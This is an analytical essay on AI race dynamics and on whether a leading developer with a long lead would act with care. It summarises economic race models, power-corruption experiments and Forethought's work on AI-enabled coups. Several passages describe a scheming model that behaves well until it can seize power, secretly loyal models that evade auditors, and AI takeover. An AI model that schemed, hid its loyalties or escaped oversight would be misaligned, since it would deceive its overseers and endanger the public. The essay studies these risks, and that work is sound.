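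### When safety earns money

Defenders of the companies reply that safety is good business. Most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from other companies that used its models directly or built them into their own products, Amodei told Big Technology (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). By the end of 2023, Anthropic already worked with 70% of the largest American banks and insurers, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. A bank that buys a model wants it to get figures right, keep records private and ignore malicious instructions hidden in a customer's email. Research that makes models follow their users' intentions helps with all three.

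Anthropic's success counts against a crude version of the selection argument. The company was founded to take more care and now makes the top-ranked model, so care has evidently not kept it from the frontier. It is less clear that care is the reason it got there, since Axios attributes the company's strong position largely to its early focus on business customers, which a less careful company could also have chosen.

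The defenders add that a successful careful company changes the rest of the industry, an idea often called the "race to the top". If customers and researchers prefer the company with better safeguards, its rivals have to copy them. According to Moran, Amodei said at the listing that the goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". Rivals have done some copying. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. But publishing a policy takes little effort. Rivals have much less reason to copy a nine-month pause, because they could use that time to catch up.

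Reliability can also mean something different to a customer than to a safety researcher. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, companies that had built their products entirely on GPT-4 looked for a second supplier, and Anthropic benefited. They were right to worry, because OpenAI seemed close to collapse. But the crisis began when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, exercising the kind of independence the company's structure had been designed to give it. Customers who depend on a model every day want a supplier that does nothing drastic, but in a safety emergency the developer might have to withdraw the model overnight.

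### Harms that customers don't notice

Wrong answers, leaks and outages soon hurt customers, who know whom to blame and can move to another supplier. Developers would therefore probably work hard to prevent harms of this kind even if they cared only about revenue.

Customers put less pressure on developers to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose one model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster and another has a one-in-10,000 chance. Both may work perfectly for years, so customers can't tell them apart by using them. Even a customer who knew the odds would have little reason to pay more for the safer model, because one purchase hardly changes the overall risk and a disaster caused by the other model would harm that customer anyway. A scheming model that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power would also satisfy customers until then.

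Some harm falls entirely on people who aren't customers. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children. The users got what they asked for, and the harm fell on the people in the pictures. xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that extra testing would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, which makes the testing worth $10 billion to the world. But Anthropic's shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, which was about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so the testing is worth at most $1.5 billion to them. If it costs $3 billion, a company that cared only about its shareholders would skip it.

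Insurance can narrow such a gap, because insurers charge riskier businesses more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The calculation also leaves out the founders' wish to stay alive, which could lead them to spend more than shareholders would, and the value that most people place on lives beyond any damages a court could award. The commercial argument therefore gives good reason to expect secure, reliable products, but much weaker reason to expect enough spending on preventing catastrophe.

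### What would count against the selection argument

If a developer repeatedly accepted large safety costs and stayed at the frontier, that would be strong evidence against the view that profit and competition decide what developers do. The costs would have to be large by the company's own standards, closer to losing a quarter's growth than to spending an extra week on testing. Customers would have to not reward the company for accepting them, and no law or scandal could have forced it to. A rival would also have to be close enough to take advantage.

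Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms is a partial example. The company lost government business, yet nine months later investors were still eager to buy its shares. But the refusal may have helped it attract other customers and staff, and it limited how people could use existing models but did not slow the development of new ones.

How easily a company can raise money also affects what we can conclude from its safety sacrifices. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) points out that investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026 even though the company had told them it "cannot assure" them of achieving its stated purpose. A company that popular with investors can afford sacrifices that might ruin it when funding is scarce. It would be much better evidence that competition doesn't decide if a developer with OpenAI's losses accepted a large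 safety cost while struggling to fill a funding round.

The selection argument becomes impossible to disprove if its supporters explain every sacrifice as marketing and every failure as the result of pressure, so they have to accept evidence against it if it comes. A more modest version, in which competition limits how much a developer can give up and its leaders decide what to do within that limit, is easier to defend. A long lead and a large cash reserve would then give those leaders more freedom, which they could use for safety or for something else.

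## The case that an unchecked leader is itself a danger

Commercial pressure is also a check on a developer. Customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, and researchers at rival companies can often tell when a developer is making false claims about its models, because they build similar ones. A developer that is nine months ahead and has cash to spare is free of most of these checks, so it can pause for safety without asking permission, but it can also do almost anything else.

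People who worry about concentrated power therefore distrust the conditions that make a careful leader possible, even if the founders mean well. A founder can change, lose an argument with colleagues or retire, and whoever runs the company next inherits the same freedom.

Caution can make this problem worse, because a decision that is right on safety grounds may still give the company more power over everyone else. If a leader holds back its best model for nine months of testing, nobody outside the company can use anything as good during that time. When OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, it kept the model away from criminals, but it also gave itself the power to choose who could use it.

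### Rulers who don't need anyone's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how serious this danger could become. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI.

Even dictators depend on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. One explanation for why mature democracies rarely have military coups is that soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems and robots could do all of this work, whoever controlled them would not have to persuade anyone. Strikes would be much less effective because the ruler could replace the strikers. The ruler could also replace the allies who had helped in the takeover, and so would never have to bargain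 with them.

One of the three risk factors the report names is an AI workforce loyal to a single person or a small group. Executives have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, whether or not they intend to seize power. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers want a new model to refuse unethical instructions, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. As a result, the model follows any legal instruction, including some that could later help someone take over.

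Another danger is secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve the institution that uses it but really serves someone else. This would be very hard to arrange today because it takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. It becomes easier if AI systems replace those colleagues. Outside auditors might also miss it, since the company could have much better AI than they do.

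The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable models. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could mean a very large gap in capability. The leader could then extend its advantage by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. Access could also narrow inside the company. Many researchers now need the best models for their jobs, but if AI systems take over the research, only a few executives may still have a reason to use those models.

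Solving alignment doesn't remove this danger, because a model that reliably does what its developer intends is also what a developer would need to seize power. A leader could use its whole lead to fix every fault that might let a model escape control, and end up with a perfectly obedient AI workforce that answers to a handful of people. Outsiders still couldn't be sure that the leader would be benevolent.

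The leader also doesn't have to plan a takeover. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) could gradually become a world government in practice. This would require a very rapid burst of AI progress. The note also lists much less dramatic possibilities, including one where bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

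The argument is weakest where it depends on conditions that don't yet exist. The coup report deals with AI that can outperform top human experts and do physical work through robots, which is far beyond the systems of 2025. AI loyalties would threaten a state only if its government and armed forces also used such systems widely. If that takes many years, a would-be ruler will still need the help of thousands of people in the meantime, and officials will have time to notice what is happening. Present leads are also short, and open-weight models soon give almost anyone something close to what the leader has now. The danger depends on the capability gap growing much larger, even if the lead in months stays the same. Davidson and his co-authors give reasons why the gap might grow, but nobody has seen AI research speed up enough to cause that.

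They also think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of those countermeasures on the way to taking control.

### One project or several

Some proposals for governing AI would combine the Western developers into a single project, often to stay ahead of China. That project would be further ahead of its remaining rivals than any company is today. Davidson and Hadshar compared having one Western project with having several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note.

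A single project would have no Western competitor to race. But this may help less than it seems, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and governments could use regulation to restrain several companies without a single project. Some benefits of competition would also disappear. Companies examine one another's models, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

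The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Combining all Western chips could speed up American development and give the United States a longer lead, part of which it could later use for a pause. But China might respond by combining its own projects, which could leave the lead no longer than before. A large state-backed project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that if a government created the project to beat China, its leaders could find it hard to stop at the crucial moment, even if they had time to do so.

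A single project could also be either more or less secure than several separate companies. It would have fewer systems to defend and probably more help from the government. But it would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. If it grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect.

Davidson and Hadshar's arguments about power are much less balanced, and weigh against a single project. They argue that it would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and that no competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, because the president can give far more attention to one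 project than to five, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. The project's designers could add checks and balances, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Competing companies have to sell access to their models to survive, whereas a single project would sell access only as a policy that its leaders could reverse.

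Their best guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They think how well a project is run probably matters more than how many projects there are.

A private company nine months ahead is in a somewhat different position because it still has rivals, though weaker ones, and paying customers. But as its lead grows, here too fewer outsiders can check its claims, and it has less reason to share its best models.

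Several developers racing one another may be more dangerous than one that is safely ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race to AGI could lower safety standards and end with people losing control of AI altogether. The paper is about the United States and China, but competing companies have a similar reason to cut corners. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that deliberately presents only the case against a single project, accepts that having many developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

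This reply assumes that AI takeover is the larger risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going from several projects to one halves the risk of AI takeover but adds five percentage points to the risk that a small group of people seizes power. If the takeover risk started at 8%, it would fall by only four points, less than the five added, but if it started at 40%, it would fall by 20. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misalignment below 10%, which helps to explain their verdict. Greenblatt and Larsen, who think takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even with a responsible leader, would have much more reason to accept one project.

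The reply also assumes that a developer with no close rival would slow down. But that developer might keep racing a foreign competitor, or want the benefits of the next model sooner. Most of the original danger would then remain, and the world would also have one powerful developer.

### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

OpenAI's founders worried about who would control AGI long before they had a product. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

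In 2017, OpenAI's founders were worried about one another. Early that year they had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and by the summer they had agreed to create a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk in an email titled "Honest Thoughts" that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they replied that his behaviour in the negotiations had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", a line quoted in Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI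 is to make the future good*.

They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them telling him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". Musk replied the same afternoon, "Guys, I've had enough," according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. OpenAI rejected Musk's terms, he later left, and Altman became chief executive.

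The emails are imperfect evidence. Sutskever and Brockman also had a stake in the company they were negotiating over, and they admitted in the same message that they had not told the full truth earlier in the talks. OpenAI published its account while Musk was suing it, and its wording has varied. An earlier OpenAI post lists the demand as "initial board control", which is weaker than absolute control, although the post also says that Musk wanted full control. Neither the emails nor OpenAI's account shows what Musk would have done with the power.

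It does show that his stated intentions did little to reassure people who knew him well and shared his aims. Sutskever and Brockman judged him by what he was asking for. Outsiders who have to decide whether to trust the head of a leading developer usually know far less about that person than Sutskever and Brockman knew about him.

### Whether power changes conduct

Watching powerful people can't show whether power corrupts, because selfish people may be more likely to seek power. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

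Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), ran two such experiments with students at a Swiss business school. In the first, they randomly chose 162 of the 478 participants to be leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and decided once how much money everyone received. Leaders could keep a default split that slightly favoured them or give up a little so that the followers got more. They could also take more for themselves, but then the followers together lost six points for every five the leader gained. Some leaders had a further option that tripled both their gain and the followers' loss.

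Leaders with one follower and no additional option had an estimated 39% chance of taking the extra money. That chance rose to 61% with three followers and to 59% with the additional option. Leaders with both took the extra money 78% of the time.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had accepted. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the option that took more from the followers, and the experimenters told everyone the results. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages. A random group of 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the very profitable option in the third, while the other 96 led one follower throughout.

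Most leaders had said beforehand that they should not take the extra money. Among those who had said so, 47% of the leaders with little power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader with growing power would take the money in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. For the other leaders, it stayed at about 14%. The rise to 25%, which came after leaders gained extra followers, was on the edge of statistical significance.

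Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, though that result would need to be repeated before anyone drew conclusions about real executives.

The design leaves some doubt about what "power" means here. With three followers, each lost only 20 points when the leader took 50, compared with 60 for a single follower, so the harm to any one person looked smaller, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. The added option also raised the leader's possible gain from 50 points to 150, so some leaders may have faced a bigger temptation without any change in character. This distinction matters less to a society deciding how much freedom to give an AI company than to a psychologist, because a long lead would also bring bigger temptations.

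*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) varied the same two things, the number of followers and the choice of payouts. Leaders with more followers reasoned less from moral principles. This may be one way power makes people more selfish, though Giurge and colleagues call their evidence for that link only suggestive.

Other research suggests that the effect of power depends more on character. DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), measured moral identity, meaning how important it is to people to have traits such as generosity. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity behaved more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one behaved less selfishly. Power seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and the others less alert.

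Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes research on 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. To make some participants feel powerful, the researchers asked them to write about a time when they had felt that way, while others described an ordinary day. Each undergraduate could then take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. Taking more points improved their chance of winning $100.

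Asking people to remember having power is a weak substitute for giving them power, and Bendahan and colleagues criticise such methods because participants may guess what the experimenters expect. Their own leaders had real control over other people's money, and honesty did not protect them from power's effects. Honesty and moral identity are different measures, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, concludes that the effects of power are not always bad and may depend on the person, since power frees people to act as they wish.

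All of this research took place in conditions very different from those at a company with a decisive lead in AI. The participants were mostly students, and the sums were small. In the Swiss experiments, the leaders were anonymous and could not be punished, so they are a poor model of an ordinary chief executive, whom a board, reporters and regulators watch. An unchecked leader would have fewer people watching, so the lack of punishment is less of a flaw here.

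The experiments also don't show what kind of person ends up running a frontier developer. The Swiss student leaders were chosen at random, whereas founders compete for years to lead. If DeCelles and colleagues are right, the effect of power on founders depends on whether that competition favours people with a strong moral identity. Nobody has tested the founders for this, and a company's description of its own values isn't enough to establish it. The cautious conclusion is that more freedom makes some people more likely to make selfish choices they sincerely rejected beforehand, and that outsiders have no good way of knowing who those people are.

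### The state and the models as checks

The founders of a leading developer cannot do whatever they like. The company still has to obey the law of the country where it works, and a government can fine it, take over its data centres or arrest its managers. Its computing suppliers could also cut it off.

The state can be an effective check only if officials know what the company has built and act before the company is too powerful to stop. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote their report in April 2025, no rule required developers to tell the public how capable their internal models were. A government could also come to rely on the company's AI for its own defence and would then be reluctant to confront the company.

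The state's power needs checks too. Forethought's coup report lists heads of state and military officials, along with leaders of AI projects, among the people most likely to attempt a takeover. In Anthropic's dispute with the US military, the government showed that it could punish a developer, but it did so because the developer had tried to limit the government's use of AI. A company that always obeyed the state would be no safer if the state wanted unchecked power.

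Another reply is that developers can train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a power grab. People who refuse illegal orders have often stopped rulers from abusing their power, and AI systems trained this way could do the same. A company could run a million of them, and none would help it seize power. This is probably the most hopeful reply, because automation would then help prevent abuses of power instead of making them easier.

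Relying on models to refuse orders assumes that the people who train them want them to refuse, and that they cannot secretly train a version that obeys. In a company with no outside supervision, the executives whom the models are supposed to restrain also decide how to train them. Another assumption is that developers can say in advance what a model should do. During a constitutional crisis, courts and a president may disagree about what is legal, and the model could lack the information to decide. Training models to refuse also conflicts with other safety work, because a model that refuses its developer's orders when it thinks they are wrong is harder to correct if its own judgement is faulty.

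Davidson and his co-authors offer one reason developers might accept outside checks on their models. No developer yet knows who will be far ahead, and each has reason to fear that a rival will be, so protections against a power grab are in every company's interest while the race is close. Once one company is nine months ahead, it has much less to gain from these protections and may be strong enough to refuse them.

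## What models of AI races say about a developer that is ahead

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study how a lead changes a developer's incentives. In most of these models, the developers are entirely selfish. If a selfish developer would slow down when it is ahead, the world doesn't have to rely on its founders' good character. Otherwise, good founders would have to keep resisting a strong incentive to race.

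Models of AI races can help show which conditions make a leader careful, but none can predict what Anthropic or Google will do, because most of the numbers in them are assumptions. Some of the models have no leader. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats its two players as identical. Others let one developer start ahead or pull ahead.

### How much safety a lead can buy

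*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model that economists still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

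A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e, overtaking would give the second team a payoff of just under s − Δ, and staying behind would give it s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

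With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Even this level uses up its whole lead, because its score is then equal to what the second team would get by dropping every precaution. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%.

Enmity between developers gives the leader a selfish reason to be benevolent, or at least to seem so. If rivals expect the leader to share what it builds, they have less to lose if it wins, and so less reason to take big risks to beat it. The leader can then take more precautions. But rivals have to believe that it will share, and the incentive disappears once the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions and still win, whatever its rivals expect.

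The leading team's advantage shrinks as more teams join the race. If capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams therefore makes disaster more likely when capabilities are visible.

In this model the most capable team always wins, which makes a lead more dependable than it is in practice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries, the front-runner's chance of winning depends instead on the size of its lead relative to the uncertainty about the technology. If both countries pause, a lead equal to the measure of uncertainty gives the front-runner a 73% chance of winning, and a lead half that size gives it 62%. When nobody knows what superintelligence will require, even a long lead may give the front-runner little more than a 50% chance.

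### Racing ahead of safety

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another, but real developers can speed up or slow down at any time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by modeling two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one.

A safety threshold marks the level of AI capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at top speed. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) tends to grow with how far the firm is above the threshold. A firm that stops above the threshold is still in danger until the threshold catches up.

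Both firms care only about their profits, and a disaster ends those profits permanently. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β, so both firms' profits rise if they advance together.

Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard compares with two amounts of profit growth. One is the extra growth they get if both race instead of keeping pace with safety, which is (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed at which the safety threshold rises. When the hazard is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the danger to the firms, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.

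The other amount, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up if it slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is higher than this, a firm at the threshold gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. If the hazard is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The firms then race if the hazard is below 0.5, pace if it is above 1, and could do either if it is between the two.

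In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races. This adds no danger, because danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability. The leader races until its capability is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both firms wait for the threshold to reach them and then advance as it rises.

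The leader may give up its entire lead, as in Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead. It accepts this because the rival will also slow down after catching up, and sharing a safe market is worth more to the leader than dominating a dangerous one.

If the leader expects the rival to keep racing, the same pause may earn it less than racing would. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. For each unit of its initial profit, the leader earns 0.3396 if it stays at the threshold until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. A selfish leader would therefore race from the start, even though it gains only about 1.5% by doing so. It would slow down if it believed the rival would stop racing after catching up.

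A leader can also pass the point where pausing is worthwhile. If its capability is far above the threshold, waiting for safety takes a long time, and the danger continues during the wait. The leader then races forever, even in the pacing equilibrium. The longer a developer postpones its pause, the more likely this becomes.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms favour pacing. Financial slack could help by making firms more patient. The effect of danger is less reassuring, because the model's firms know exactly how large the hazard is. Real developers disagree enormously about it, and one that wrongly believed the hazard was low would race even if pacing were in its own interest.

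### What a rival can see

Fudenberg and Koh also account for unreleased models by assuming that rivals learn about a firm's new capabilities only when it releases them, after a fixed delay. The firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard is low, and can if it is high, regardless of the length of the delay. In between, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

A firm that has agreed to advance no faster than safety does can secretly switch to full speed, and its rival notices only after a delay. If safety advances at half the firm's top speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains three months' worth of full-speed progress on its rival. The rival can then start racing too, but it has already fallen behind.

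A leader that wants its rival to pace can therefore gain by letting outsiders see its internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, could track this work from inside the company.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing AI cannot restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing. If the delays are long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In the model, this never happens when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped and stopping would eventually be worthwhile.

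Trust also matters, because if each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, neither stops. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can make things worse over some range, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows nothing has little reason to cut its precautions slightly, since this probably won't change who wins, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut them to stay ahead.

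The results differ mainly because teams in the 2013 model choose once. They can use information to judge how much safety they can take on without falling behind, but not to reward a rival for slowing down. Frontier developers release several models a year and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are more realistic for them. The effect of information also depends on what a developer reveals. Proof that it is keeping to an agreed pace could reassure a rival, while news that it is only weeks behind could alarm one.

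### More firms and more money

Unlike the previous two approaches, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes doom less likely but delays AGI.

When more firms split the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk of doom when AGI arrives goes up. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an interview with her university's policy school that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it races, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

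More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above it, they make doom more likely.

Anthropic's $230 billion could therefore help or hurt, depending on how many serious competitors it has. Whether three or four leading developers are already too many depends on things nobody has measured, such as how much a given amount of spending improves safety. But the model counts against the idea that financial slack alone makes a developer careful.

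Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about promises. If a firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. But such a commitment is hard to make convincing. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may also support regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. A leader that asks for regulation may therefore not be acting out of benevolence.

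Firms can delay a release for reasons other than care. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. The advantage of being first can lead firms to release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait for a rival's release to reveal the problems. A developer far ahead of its rivals can't learn from them in this way, so it has to find the problems itself.

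### The price of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much safety a selfish developer would want in return for waiting. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If they put half into capability research and 5% into safety research, the period lasts 18 months.

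Waiting gives safety researchers time to learn more, and a year of their work at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But it also means people live with dangerous models for longer. If researchers learned nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and neither a selfish developer nor a whole industry acting together would slow down.

Gan measures the benefit of another month by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. He calls the reduction the value of a month, V. A developer accepts one more month of delay if

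V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. The winner of the race gets a commercial prize, which is a share π of everything the developers stand to gain, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning that prize.

The rule comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by waiting a month. Its delay lowers the risk for the whole industry by only V/N, because the other developers' models are still dangerous. It loses r by getting its payoff later, and κ(N − 1)π/N by having a smaller chance of winning the prize. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

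The N in front of r reflects the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain, but each considers only its own loss. When one of three equal developers waits, it bears the full loss from waiting but considers only a third of the benefit.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With three developers, Nr is 0.75% and competition for the prize adds 7.5%, so a developer won't wait another month unless the benefit is at least 8.3%. If all three waited a month for a benefit of that size, a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to about 27%. With only one developer, the prize term disappears and the minimum benefit falls to r, or 0.25%, so that developer would wait for a benefit 33 times smaller.

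This comparison depends heavily on κ, which Gan didn't measure. He chose it so that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows partly from his assumption about how hard developers race.

Having a lead changes the hurdle much less than having no rivals does. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. The table applies this to a developer with two rivals that are equally far behind. The last column comes from putting the resulting chances of winning into his formula for a single developer's payoff.

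| Lead over both rivals | Chance of winning the prize | Value a month must have before the leader waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 8.3% |
| 6 months | 44% | 7.9% |
| 9 months | 50% | 7.5% |
| 12 months | 55% | 7.0% |
| 24 months | 75% | 4.6% |

In Gan's model, a developer nine months ahead is only a little more willing to wait than one in a tied three-way race. It has more to lose from a catastrophe because it can expect to win more. But another month's lead also improves its chances slightly more than it would in a tie, since an extra month matters most when the chances of winning are about even. Only a lead of several years makes a developer almost as willing to wait as one with no rivals. Each developer in the model chooses one pace for the whole period, so the model can't show whether a leader would slow down for a few months at the most dangerous stage.

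The formula also gives a rough idea of how much financial slack matters. Suppose a developer short of money discounts the future at 1% a month instead of 0.25%. In a race among three such developers, the hurdle rises only from 8.3% to 10.5%, but for a developer alone it quadruples. So money would affect a developer's patience most when no rival is close.

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and derives the other two from it and his other assumptions. When he starts from 25% instead, the hurdle for three racing developers falls to 1.7%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't produce the race he assumes, whatever the value of κ.

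### One developer's restraint or a common rule

A common rule limits every competing developer at once, so none of them falls behind and loses the prize by following it. In Gan's model, the developers' best common rule cuts the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 0.06%. The period then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

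If only one of the three developers slows to that rate, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The restrained developer gives up almost all its research and achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. With a milder limit of 10%, the risk falls to 68% if one developer follows it and to 52% if all three do.

Rivals don't always slow down when one developer holds back. Gan shows that a little restraint by one developer can make the others speed up when all the developers are evenly matched and the prize is small compared with what they keep whether or not they win it. This makes the effect of a good example hard to predict, even if the developer setting it is sincere.

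The length of the delay matters too. The best common rule adds 51 months, far more than any lead a developer has had. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. In this scenario, a leader that pauses for nine months may do some good, but far less than the full rule would.

Raising safety spending without limiting speed also reduces risk less than it could. If every developer puts 25% of its computing power into safety, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. The developers use part of the added safety to race faster, and put all their remaining computing power into capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety spending lowers the risk to about 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

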